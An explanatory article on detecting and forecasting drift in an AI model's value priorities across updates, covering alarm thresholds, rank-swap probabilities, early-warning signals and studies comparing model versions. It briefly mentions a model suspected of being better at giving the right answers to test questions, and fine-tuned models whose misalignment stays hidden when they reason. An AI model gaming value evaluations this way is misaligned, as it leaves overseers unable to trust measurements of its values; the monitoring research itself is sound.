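When the alarm is set to detect a fall in honesty's margin from 0.60 to 0.05, each choice of harm prevention adds 0.32 to the sum and each choice of honesty subtracts 0.23. With a threshold of 4, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about every 1,900 choices and an average delay of roughly 90 choices in detecting a real fall. A threshold of 6 raises these figures to about 15,000 and 140. The alarm is much slower to detect a change it wasn't designed for. If the margin only halves to 0.30, as in case A, the average delay at a threshold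 of 4 is more than 200 choices.

Höhle used the method to watch for a drop of 0.5 in the strength of the football club Bayern Munich, with a threshold that would give a false alarm about once in 100 seasons. The method raised no alarm between 1990 and 2009. It treats the starting values as known, but researchers have to estimate them. In Höhle's example on the ages of chickenpox patients, the calculated chance of a false alarm within 18 months was 5.8 per cent, but allowing for errors in the starting values gave a range of 1.3 to 7.0 per cent.

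Tests on other kinds of drift show that results depend heavily on the threshold. *KAISEN* (2026), which monitors the fairness of clinical risk models, cut false alarms more than fivefold by doubling its threshold, but its average delay rose from 1.46 to 2.87 monitoring windows and it detected 38 of 48 artificial shifts instead of 41. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a cumulative-sum rule on GPT-4o mini and applied it unchanged to two other models, where the rule detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. Neither study measured value margins, but the second is a reason to set the threshold separately for each model, using repeated surveys of a version known to be unchanged.

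## When a shrinking margin makes a swap likely

If a survey shows that honesty's margin over harm prevention has shrunk, the chance that the next few updates will reverse their order depends on both the size of the remaining margin and its *volatility*. Volatility is how much the margin typically changes from one update to the next. A typical update could erase a margin of 0.30 if updates usually move it by 0.40, but not if they usually move it by 0.05.

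### Stable scores, unstable ranks

Blumm, Ghoshal and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of Ranking Processes in Complex Systems*, asked why some rankings hardly change while others change daily. They studied six: words by their use in print, companies by stock-market value, diseases by diagnoses in Medicare (the US health insurance programme), physics papers by citations, Twitter hashtags by use and Wikipedia articles by page views. Each item's score, x, is its share of the total, and the researchers model its change over time as

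rate of change of x = A·x^α + B·x^β × noise − φ·x

A is the item's "fitness", its tendency to gain share. B sets the amount of random noise, α and β are exponents, and φ keeps the shares adding up to one. Without noise, each score would settle at a level that depends on the item's fitness, and a little noise makes it fluctuate around that level.

A stable score doesn't guarantee a stable rank, because the next item's score may be so close that the two fluctuations overlap. A rank holds only if

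average score at this rank − average score at the next rank > size of the fluctuation

The model has three regimes. When B is small, both scores and ranks are stable. Above one critical level of B, scores stay near their usual values but neighbouring items swap ranks. Above a higher level, scores vary so widely that no item keeps a stable rank. Blumm and colleagues compare the regimes to a solid, a liquid and a gas.

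Words, companies and diagnoses were in the stable regime, with B around 0.001. Citations, hashtags and page views were in the most volatile regime, with B between 0.01 and 0.1. None of the six was in the middle regime, which resembles an AI model with steady utilities and a few near-ties, so the evidence for that regime comes from the equation and simulations. A commentary by Caldarelli (2012), *The Longevity of Rankings*, puts citations in the middle regime, but the original paper does not. Barthelemy (2023), in *Stochastic equations and cities*, finds the ranking model a useful guide to how scores and ranks are connected but warns that it "should probably not be trusted in its details".

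The inequality also isn't a sharp boundary. If two neighbouring scores fluctuate independently, with normal distributions of equal variance, they will still be in reverse order about 24 per cent of the time when the gap is exactly at the threshold.

### A random-walk forecast

A random walk turns the comparison of gap and fluctuation into a probability. The version here is an illustration, not a finding about language models. The margin starts at d, and each update changes it by an average amount m plus a random amount with a standard deviation of s, the volatility. After k updates, the expected margin is d + mk. Because the random changes partly cancel, their combined spread is s√k, not sk. The chance that the order is the reverse of the original one after k updates is

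P(reversed at the end) = Φ(−(d + mk) / (s√k))

The table uses a volatility of 0.2 and four updates. It also shows the chance that the order reverses at some point, even if it changes back.

| Margin now | Average change per update | Reversed after the fourth update | Reversed after at least one of the four | Crosses zero at some point if the margin moves continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 7% | 8% | 13% |
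| 0.05 | 0 | 45% | 66% | 90% |
| 0.60 | −0.10 | 31% | 34% | 43% |

With no trend, a margin of 0.05 has close to an even chance of reversal after four updates. The chance can't exceed 50 per cent because honesty starts slightly ahead. A steady fall of 0.10 per update more than quadruples the risk for the wide margin. The trend matters more over longer periods because its effect grows with the number of updates, k, while the random spread grows only with √k.

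The last column uses formulas from *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (Clauset, Kogan and Redner, 2015), which calculates how likely a lead is to survive until the end of a game. Without a trend, the chance of crossing zero is exactly double the chance of ending below zero, because a margin that reaches zero is equally likely to finish on either side. These formulas suit a margin that moves in many tiny steps, such as during a long training run. The fourth column is the right one for four separate updates. In that column, two nearly tied values will probably swap at least once, so a single swap between them is weak evidence of a lasting change.

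Clauset and colleagues checked their model against about 40,000 games. It predicts that a 10-point basketball lead is 90 per cent safe with just under eight minutes left. Across all basketball leads, it overestimated the chance that a lead would hold by at most 6.2 per cent. In college football, small leads were much safer than it predicted, perhaps because many teams are badly mismatched and the leader is often the stronger side.

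### Estimating the volatility

The volatility of 0.2 is made up. A researcher can estimate a real one from how much a margin changed over past updates, but those changes include sampling error. With 200 choices per date, sampling error alone would make a margin that never moved appear to have a volatility of about 0.20. The researcher must therefore subtract the squared standard error of the change from the observed variance. If the observed spread is 0.28, the true volatility is about 0.20. Using 0.28 would double the forecast for the 0.60 margin, from 7 to 14 per cent.

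A few updates also give only a very rough estimate of volatility. If four past changes suggest a volatility of 0.2 and sampling error is negligible, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.57, and the chance of reversing a margin of 0.60 could be anywhere from 0.6 to 30 per cent. Combining changes from many pairs narrows the range if the pairs have similar volatilities, but one update affects all the pairs, so the range narrows less than it would if they changed independently. Bong and colleagues cite a statistical model for utilities that change over time, published in 1994 by Fahrmeir and Tutz, who adapted Bradley–Terry to sports tournaments with changing team strengths.

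A developer can measure part of the volatility by repeating the same training with different random seeds. Liu and colleagues did this for their scores of political agreement, using two extra seeds for each of five training paths, and reported the standard deviation across runs. This method doesn't capture the volatility that comes from using different data in real updates, which is probably the largest source.

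### Where the forecast fails

The formula assumes that future changes resemble past ones and don't depend on the current margin. But a shrinking margin may settle above zero. Suppose successive measurements of the margin are 0.60, 0.35, 0.23 and 0.16. The average change is about −0.15, and with a volatility of 0.05, the formula predicts that a reversal within four more updates is almost certain. But each fall is about half the previous one, so the margin may be settling near 0.10.

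Training can follow such a pattern. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how often models' replies supported, opposed or stayed neutral on 11 topics. Supervised fine-tuning on chat logs raised one Llama model's share of neutral replies on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share nearly reached its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. Later preference training on standard datasets changed the shares little.

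Some training methods also limit movement. Bhatia and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers with opposite stances. PPO, which penalises departures from the starting model, barely changed the share of supportive replies on immigration. Direct preference optimization raised it by 53 points when support was the preferred stance. SimPO, whose training signal fades once the preferred answer is more likely than the rejected one by a set amount, raised it by 15. The team attributes SimPO's smaller shift to that target, but changing the target hardly affected the results, so the explanation is uncertain. The study measured shares of stances rather than margins between values, but its results show why a trend from early in training can mislead.

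A margin may also return to a long-run mean. A simple model of this is

next margin = mean + a × (current margin − mean) + random change

where a is the fraction of a deviation that remains after each update. If a is 0.5, the mean is 0.60 and the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, a margin that has fallen to 0.05 has less than a 1 per cent chance of being reversed after four updates. The random walk gives 45 per cent.

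*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers some evidence of such a pull. It reports that when further fine-tuning works against what models learned after pretraining (their initial training on large amounts of text), they return quickly towards their pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the training examples that differ most from the model's own predictions trigger this return most strongly. The pull could also cause a swap. If pretraining left harm prevention ahead by 0.20 and later training gave honesty its lead of 0.60, the same equation with a mean of −0.20 gives a 74 per cent chance of reversal after four updates.

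Quick recoveries can have other causes, however. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and more risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

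One large update can reverse a wide margin. Suppose nine updates in ten are minor, with a volatility of 0.1, and one in ten is major, with a volatility of 0.6. The overall volatility is 0.21. If every update had that volatility, a margin of 0.60 would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of reversing at the next update. The true chance is 1.6 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility of a major update. Someone who had seen only minor updates would estimate the chance as near zero. Clauset and colleagues note the same problem in American football, where averaging touchdowns with smaller scores understates the risk to an apparently safe lead.

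*Dynamics of ranking* (Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues, 2021) studied 30 ranked lists, ranging from cities to sports players. In most, items mainly drifted past their neighbours, but long jumps were more common in the most changeable lists, such as GitHub software projects ranked by daily popularity. In the paper's model, an item that jumps lands at a random rank, however wide the gap to its neighbour. It is therefore safer to estimate the volatility of value margins separately for minor updates and for new model generations.

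Two values can also move together, which makes a swap less likely. If the utilities of honesty and harm prevention each have a volatility of 0.2 and move independently, their margin has a volatility of 0.28. If their changes have a correlation of 0.9, the margin's volatility is 0.09. A margin of 0.60 then has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reversal after four updates, compared with 14 per cent without the correlation. Blumm and colleagues likewise expect related items to hold their ranks better. Calculating volatility from past changes in the margin itself, not from the two utilities, accounts for this correlation.

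Uniform shrinkage does not necessarily make a swap more likely. If the scale halves, as it may have done in case A, the margin d falls from 0.60 to 0.30. If updates still alter the underlying preferences as much as before, the volatility s also halves, and the chance of reversal after four updates stays at 7 per cent. A researcher who combined the new margin with the old volatility would forecast 23 per cent.

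### Whether slower recovery can warn of a swap

Slower recovery from small disturbances may be another warning sign. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews evidence that ecosystems, climates and other systems can recover more slowly before they change abruptly. For a margin that returns to its mean, slower recovery would mean that a in the equation rises towards 1. Each measurement would then be closer to the previous one, and the long-run spread, s/√(1 − a²), would grow. With s at 0.2, the spread doubles from 0.23 to 0.46 as a rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Scheffer and colleagues cite an increase in the variance of a patient's brain activity minutes before an epileptic seizure.

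These signals appear only in a system that returns to an equilibrium and gradually approaches a threshold where that equilibrium disappears. Detecting them can take a long series of measurements. Scheffer and colleagues warn that a sudden, permanent change in outside conditions gives no such signal, and a model update is that kind of change. A model's parameters are fixed between updates, so repeated surveys under the same conditions differ only by sampling error and show no recovery toward an equilibrium.

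A swap also doesn't require a tipping point. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, list the marks of this kind of critical transition, including an abrupt shift, a feedback that drives it, and resistance to reversing it. Two nearly tied values can swap with hardly any change in the model's choices, and without any feedback pushing the margin further. A more volatile margin makes a swap more likely, but this is also true in the random walk, which has no tipping point.

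Even in ecology the signals have a mixed record. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on plankton in nine lakes, and most did no better than chance. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that looking back from known collapses can mislead, because a chance run of disturbances can cause a collapse and also raise the variance just beforehand. A researcher who looked for warning signs only in pairs of values that had already swapped would face the same problem.

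There seems to be no published test of whether slower recovery or rising variance precedes a swap in a language model's values. The nearest studies measure other things:

- *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports a peak in the variance of a model's accuracy as it suddenly learns to solve a problem. But the variance of any right-or-wrong result is highest at 50 per cent, so some peak is likely even without a tipping point. The variance of single choices between two values also peaks at an even split.
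- Rao and colleagues looked for abrupt turns in a model's parameters during fine-tuning, which earlier work had linked to misalignment. The turns did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.
- *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an alert when its measure of drift rises too fast, which is a test of speed, not of recovery.
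- *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) trained probes on models' internal activity to predict when their text would start repeating itself. On a Mistral model, the probes caught 99 per cent of failures, but more than half of the time they gave no warning before the repetition began.

An open-weight model allows a direct test on values. A researcher could nudge one margin with a small amount of fine-tuning, resume the original training and measure how quickly the margin recovers. Repeating this at several checkpoints would show whether recovery slows before the two values swap.

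## Orders and magnitudes in models measured before and after an update

Few researchers have given the same value test to successive versions of a model, and those who have mostly report average scores or shares of answers, not fitted margins. Their results still show how the order of values and the gaps between them change from one version to the next.

### GPT-4o: a steady order and a narrowing spread

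*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models on the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory. These include benevolence (care for people close to oneself), universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and self-direction (independent thought and action). The team collected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an advice column and an internet forum, and used GPT-4o to write five replies to each. For each reply, about 46 people rated how similar it was to their own thoughts. A reply became a test item for benevolence if people who valued benevolence tended to identify with it.

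Each model then rated the replies on the same six-point scale. A value's score is the model's average rating for that value's items, minus its average for all items. The gaps between scores are therefore differences in average ratings, not log-odds from forced choices, so they don't convert into choice probabilities.

The table shows the orders that follow from the published scores. The number in brackets is each value's lead over the next one.

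| Place | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4o, November 2024 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benevolence (0.17) | Benevolence (0.20) | Benevolence (0.05) |
| 2 | Self-direction (0.15) | Self-direction (0.03) | Self-direction (0.21) |
| 3 | Universalism (0.15) | Security (0.04) | Security (0.08) |
| 4 | Security (0.17) | Universalism (0.13) | Universalism (0.03) |
| 5 | Conformity (0.21) | Stimulation (0.13) | Stimulation (0.05) |
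| 6 | Stimulation (0.16) | Conformity (0.10) | Conformity (0.00) |
| 7 | Hedonism (0.08) | Hedonism (0.12) | Hedonism (0.07) |
| 8 | Power (0.05) | Power (0.02) | Power (0.05) |
| 9 | Tradition (0.06) | Achievement (0.29) | Achievement (0.14) |
| 10 | Achievement | Tradition | Tradition |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Rho with the previous column | – | 0.96 | 0.997 |

The rank correlations show almost no change in order, but the spread of the scores halved. Between the last two columns, no value overtook another. Benevolence's lead over self-direction fell from 0.20 to 0.05, while self-direction's lead over security grew from 0.03 to 0.21.

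The last column's label covers whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time, so it isn't a clean "after" measurement. Han and colleagues suggest that optimization for chat made the model's scores more moderate.

They also tested a version from August 2024. Self-direction led universalism by 0.15 in May, trailed it by 0.17 in August and led again by 0.07 in November, so a comparison of only May and November would miss both changes in order. Self-direction's lead over security fell from 0.30 in May to 0.07 in August and 0.03 in November, but their order did not change.

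The scores come without margins of error, so the change in any single gap is uncertain. The test averages at most about 55 items per value. If the change in a model's rating of one item has a standard deviation of one point, the change in the gap between two values has a standard error of at least 0.19. The 0.27 fall in self-direction's lead over security would then be less than 1.5 standard errors.

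A high rho between versions is also weak evidence that an update preserved a model's particular priorities, because many models share the same broad order. The order for xAI's Grok-2 differs from that for the May version of GPT-4o only in the last two places, which gives a rho of 0.99. By this measure, the May version was closer to Grok-2 than to its November successor. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) found similar agreement in shares of choices. They offered models from four families six actions in each of 1,079 dilemmas, and every model most often picked the actions that stood for care and fairness.

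### Mistral Small: a new order or a new way of answering

Mistral Small changed far more between September 2024 and January 2025.

| Place | September 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stimulation (0.26) | Benevolence (0.32) |
| 2 | Conformity (0.11) | Self-direction (0.01) |
| 3 | Universalism (0.09) | Security (0.19) |
| 4 | Hedonism (0.01) | Universalism (0.20) |
| 5 | Power (0.00) | Stimulation (0.26) |
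| 6 | Achievement (0.13) | Hedonism (0.07) |
| 7 | Security (0.07) | Conformity (0.07) |
| 8 | Benevolence (0.16) | Power (0.32) |
| 9 | Self-direction (0.19) | Achievement (0.22) |
| 10 | Tradition | Tradition |

Benevolence rose from −0.22 to 0.92 and self-direction from −0.38 to 0.60. The rank correlation (rho) between the old and new orders is about −0.08, so the old order does not predict the new one. The standard deviation of the scores nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.50. Either statistic would have alerted an observer, but only the individual scores show that benevolence and self-direction both rose and that benevolence was higher both times. The new order matches that of GPT-4o in November, except that conformity and hedonism are swapped.

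Han and colleagues call this a substantial realignment. Their personality results suggest that the two versions also used the rating scale differently. For five personality traits, scored without subtracting the overall average, the older version's ratings averaged between 1.86 and 2.40, and the newer version's between 3.54 and 4.29. No other model in that comparison averaged below 2.60 on any trait. The older version apparently rejected most replies as unlike itself. Subtracting the average corrects for generally low ratings, but it can't restore distinctions lost when a model gives most items the lowest ratings. A forced choice avoids this problem because the model can't reject both options.

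All these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are several generations old. Comparing them shows what can happen between versions, but not how much current models change.

### Which stage of training sets the values

Comparing released versions of a model can't show which part of an update caused a change. Bhatia and colleagues therefore tracked the stances in models' replies during training. They asked 50 questions per topic, generated five replies to each, and used GPT-4o to sort the replies into three stances. For each topic, this gives the share of replies that took each stance. Because they scored each topic separately, the results don't include a ranking of values or the margins between them.

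They use two measures of change. *Drift magnitude* is a stance's share at the end of a training stage minus its share at the start. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before the share comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. If a share rises and then falls back to its starting value, its drift magnitude is zero, so the measure misses the change, just as comparing May with November misses GPT-4o's temporary swap. Drift time can mislead when a share barely changes, because it may already be within that interval at the start.

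Supervised fine-tuning set most of the stances, and the direction depended on the training data. Training one Llama model on chat logs in which 72 per cent of sampled examples were neutral raised the share of neutral replies on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model instead on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which 67 per cent of sampled examples were supportive, raised the share of neutral replies by 1 point and supportive replies by 15.

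Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference optimization using two public datasets. They describe its effect as minimal or absent, but their figures vary by topic. On abortion, no stance's share of replies changed by more than 13 percentage points. On climate change, the share of supportive replies rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO.

The researchers attribute the generally small effect to a small "value gap" in the data. In standard datasets, the chosen and rejected answers express nearly the same values and differ mostly in length, tone or style, so learning to prefer one over the other does little to change a model's stance. The team tested this explanation with 9,453 pairs of opposing answers. With this wider gap, direct preference optimization shifted stances strongly, but PPO moved them further only when the researchers weakened its penalty, so the value gap explains only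 part of the small effect.

The experiment used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for the safety properties of Google's Gemini. If the pattern holds for commercial models generally, new supervised fine-tuning is a stronger reason to remeasure margins than another round of ordinary preference training.

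Post-training can also change some scores and not others. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire on beliefs about the world, rather than value priorities, before and after post-training. Average scores for the beliefs that the world is good, safe and alive fell significantly, but the score for the belief that it is enticing did not.

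### When reasoning hides or imitates a change

Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the proportion that was subtly harmful, and measured the share of aligned answers before and after. Llama 3.1 8B's answers became less aligned as the harmful proportion grew. Qwen3.5-9B reasons before it answers, and its answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the answers of the same fine-tuned Qwen models shifted steadily as the harmful proportion grew. Testing only the default setting could therefore miss a change that appears when an operator shortens or disables reasoning to save money.

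A change in reasoning can also look like a change in values. In *Value Portrait*, turning on reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the benevolence score from 0.65 to 0.95 and the standard deviation of the ten value scores from 0.39 to 0.50. The rho between the value rankings with and without reasoning is 0.95, slightly lower than the rho between the May and November versions of GPT-4o.

Providers may change how often a model reasons before answering without changing the model's name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that the model it tested reasoned before 59 per cent of its answers in June. In August, the configuration that came closest to restoring that amount of reasoning made the model reason before every answer. Researchers comparing two dates should therefore record how often the model reasoned, as well as the setting they requested.

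### Tests repeated on newer models

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) mapped survey answers from 106 models onto Schwartz's ten values. Their main comparison lists each model's top three values, its distance from the average human profile and how widely its answers vary.

| Model | Top three values | Distance from human average | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism | 1.079 | 0.099 |
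| GPT-4o | Stimulation, universalism, achievement | 0.952 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction | 1.027 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism | 0.974 | 0.150 |

Stimulation ranks first every time, but the comparison doesn't show whether its lead grew or shrank. Neither does the distance from the human average, because two models can be equally far from it in different directions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that value profiles become more concentrated from one generation to the next, but the scatter is largest for GPT-5. Their test also ranks stimulation first for GPT-4o, while *Value Portrait* ranks it fifth or sixth, so switching tests would look like a large change in the model.

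Other studies measure the size of changes but don't rank values. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four families of open models through three generations each, using five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. Scores moved by an average of 8 percentage points in either direction from one generation to the next, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation without real change. Nearly half of the changes were declines, so letting them offset the gains in the average would have hidden much of the movement. Near a 50–50 split, a change of 8 points is about 0.32 in log-odds. If the shares of choices favoring one value over another moved as much, many of the small margins between adjacent values could reverse in one generation, but benchmark scores don't show whether they do.

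*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive models review the same research papers. When told that about 30 per cent of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 per cent. Nineteen papers went from acceptance to rejection, and none went the other way. The two versions could therefore rank the papers identically and differ only in strictness. Forced choices between pairs of papers would miss such a change, because they measure which paper a model prefers, not whether it would accept either.

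Developers also repeat preference tests. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic had several of its models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 synthetic tasks. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of the card, Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with task difficulty of any model tested. It was also the first model to show a significant preference for tasks with more autonomy. The magnitude of these correlations indicates how closely preferences follow a feature of the tasks, not how strong the preferences are.

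Some comparisons give neither ranks nor magnitudes. In *Claude Opus 5*, a July 2026 review of Anthropic's welfare assessment of the model, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5 endorsed its constitution, Anthropic's statement of its intended values, at levels similar to other recent Claude models. He objects that calling its welfare "broadly similar" to that of earlier models blurs real differences among them. He also suspects that Opus 5 is better at giving the right answers to test questions. If so, a stable score could conceal a change.

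No published study appears to give fitted margins between the same values for successive released versions of a model. The Center for AI Safety dashboard gives fitted utilities with confidence intervals for 2026 models, but these cover people, companies and countries rather than values, and the dashboard describes no repeated survey of later versions. It publishes its exact questions and the result of every pairing, so anyone could put the same questions to a model's successor and fit both sets of choices the same way.

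## Whether small margins are the ones that flip

The random-walk forecast assumes that an update reverses small margins more often than large ones. The closest evidence on opinions comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained political leanings into language models and then tried to remove them. They used survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers matching the first group's majority rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points.

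Three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B) each went through five training paths. All five began with supervised fine-tuning. One ended there, and the other four continued with direct preference optimization, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same question and rewards the better ones.

The team then took the answers that matched either group's majority and calculated an agreement score, the share of those answers that matched the first group's majority. A score of 0.5 is neutral. The score does not reflect how firmly the model answers each question.

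### What it takes to remove a preference

Liu and colleagues prepared 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose scores for agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each again on every mixture. After a second round of supervised fine-tuning, all 11 became neutral at a mixture between 40 and 60 per cent, whatever their starting score. With direct preference optimization, versions with a stronger initial preference needed a larger majority of opposing opinions to become neutral. On the paths that included GRPO, some versions didn't become neutral under any mixture.

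In a random walk, each update adds to or subtracts from the current margin, so a wide lead takes more to erase. Direct preference optimization works roughly this way. After supervised fine-tuning, however, the final score depended mainly on the new data and hardly at all on the old score, so a wide margin is weak protection against further supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, supervised fine-tuning also set most of the models' stances.

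On the questions that the training covered, models from all five paths favoured the more common opinion more heavily than its share of the examples would suggest. A modest imbalance in an update's data could therefore move a model further than its developer expects. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mix of opinions in the data.

### Neutral models with different histories

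The team next tested how easily the trained versions of Llama changed their answers. The flip rate here is the share of questions on which a model switched to the other group's answer, among those where it had sided with the group it agreed with more. The table shows three of the five interventions, for models with two stages of training.

| Preference after the first and the final stage | Mild change to the prompt | Stronger change to the prompt | Further training towards the other group |
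|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral | 21% | 58% | 27% |
| Republican, Republican | 0% | 2% | 20% |
| Democratic, Democratic | 2% | 14% | 26% |
| Republican, neutral | 4% | 7% | 28% |
| Democratic, neutral | 1% | 5% | 39% |

In the first column, neutral models seem to change their answers more often only if they were neutral from the start. Models that were neutral throughout changed 21 per cent of these answers, against 0 to 2 per cent for models with a steady preference. Models that started with a clear preference and ended up neutral changed only 1 to 4 per cent, although their final scores were similar to those of the always-neutral models.

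Further training is the intervention most like an update, and a steady preference gave only a small advantage there. Models with a steady preference flipped on 20 to 26 per cent of answers, compared with 27 per cent for models that had always been neutral. The gap was wider after three stages of training, when the flip rates were 25 to 28 per cent and 50 per cent. The least stable neutral models at that point were those that had begun with a Republican preference. They changed 84 per cent of their answers, though their final scores alone would not have distinguished them from other neutral models.

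One possible explanation is that a model can get a neutral score either by being nearly undecided on every question or by firmly taking one side on half of them and the other side on the rest. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that direct preference optimization left models highly confident in their answers whatever the mixture.

The same ambiguity affects value margins. Suppose two models each pick honesty over loyalty in half of all dilemmas. The first model's log-odds of choosing honesty are zero in every dilemma, while the second's are 3 in half of them and −3 in the other half. If an update adds 0.2 to the log-odds in every dilemma, honesty's share rises to 55 per cent in the first model but only to 50.9 per cent in the second, even though both began with a margin of zero.

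### Predicting how many choices flip

Compressed copies of a model allow cleaner measurements. Engineers often compress a model by quantizing it, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits. The rounding changes the parameters slightly, regardless of what they do. With an open-weight model, researchers can get the margin on each question from the original's logits and then see which answers change in the copy.

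*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. A flip is an answer that goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after compression. As many as 13.6 per cent of answers flipped, but accuracy usually changed by less than 2 percentage points because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

Answers were more likely to flip when the model gave its best and second-best options similar probabilities. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gap between those probabilities averaged 0.76 for correct answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. Rounding the model to four bits changed 5 per cent of its correct answers and 13 per cent of its wrong ones.

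Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derived an approximation for the number of flips. She compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies, and counted how often the most likely next token changed. The margin in this case is the difference in log-probability between the two most likely tokens, which has the same unit as log-odds. The approximation is

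share of choices that flip ≈ density of margins at zero × average shift ÷ 2

The density is the share of choices per unit of margin, measured close to zero. If 10 per cent of choices have margins below 0.10, the density is 1. At that density, 16 per cent of choices have margins below 0.16, and a shift of 0.16 towards zero would reverse them. Half of all shifts go towards zero, so 8 per cent of choices would flip.

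This assumes that shifts are equally likely to widen or narrow a margin, don't depend on its size, and are small compared with the spread of the margins. Compression nearly met these conditions. At close calls, a median of 50.4 per cent of shifts moved the margin towards zero. The typical number of flips was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted number, depending on the kind of text.

For a long list of values, the approximation would forecast how many pairs change order. The 16 values in LitmusValues form 120 pairs. Suppose 12 of those pairs have margins below 0.10, which gives a density of 1, and an update has a volatility of 0.2, which makes the average shift about 0.16. About 8 per cent of the pairs, or ten of them, should then reverse. Kendall's tau is 1 minus twice the share of reversed pairs, so the expected tau is

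τ ≈ 1 − density × average shift

or 0.84 in this example. A researcher could therefore estimate from the margins how far the next update is likely to lower a rank correlation that currently stands at 1.

Five values have too few pairs for a reliable density, but adding up each pair's chance of reversal gives the expected number of reversed pairs. With a volatility of 0.2 for every pair and no trend, the expected number for the invented model is 0.26 after one update from the first date. In case B, it is 0.67, and the pair of honesty and harm prevention accounts for 0.40 of that.

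Felicio warns that for fine-tuning the pattern "must be checked, not assumed". Rounding shifts margins in no preferred direction, but developers often train a model to favour one kind of answer. If an update pushed every margin towards zero by the same average amount as rounding shifts them, twice as many pairs would reverse as under rounding.

### How well the original margin picks out the flips

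The approximation predicts how many choices flip. Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested in *Sirius-Tiamat* whether the margin also shows which ones flip. They altered a small model of 421 million parameters that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options. It isn't a chatbot, but its margins are also differences in log-probability.

The measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped answer had a smaller margin before the change than a randomly chosen unflipped one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every flipped answer had a smaller margin than every unflipped one.

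| Change to the model | Answers that flipped | AUROC of the original margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 5.4% | 0.91 |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 15.3% | 0.78 |
| Removing 4 of 16 attention heads in each layer | 27.4% | 0.72 |

The margin was most informative when the change was small. The random part of the shift in the margin had a standard deviation of 0.14 in the 8-bit version and 2.47 in the 3-bit version, which was enough to reverse some wide margins too.

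A high AUROC also doesn't mean that most small margins flip. On questions like those in the model's training data, about 50 of 1,221 answers had margins below 1, but rounding to 8 bits changed only six answers. Nearly all the answers with small margins stayed the same because the shifts were smaller than the margins.

Margins were smaller, and answers flipped more often, on questions unlike the training data. On 800 such questions from public tests, 59 per cent of margins were below 1, compared with 4 per cent on the familiar questions. Rounding to 4 bits flipped 21.4 per cent of the answers to the public questions and 4.3 per cent of the answers to the familiar ones. A researcher who tests only easy conflicts, such as honesty against a trivial convenience, could therefore greatly underestimate how many close conflicts an update will reverse.

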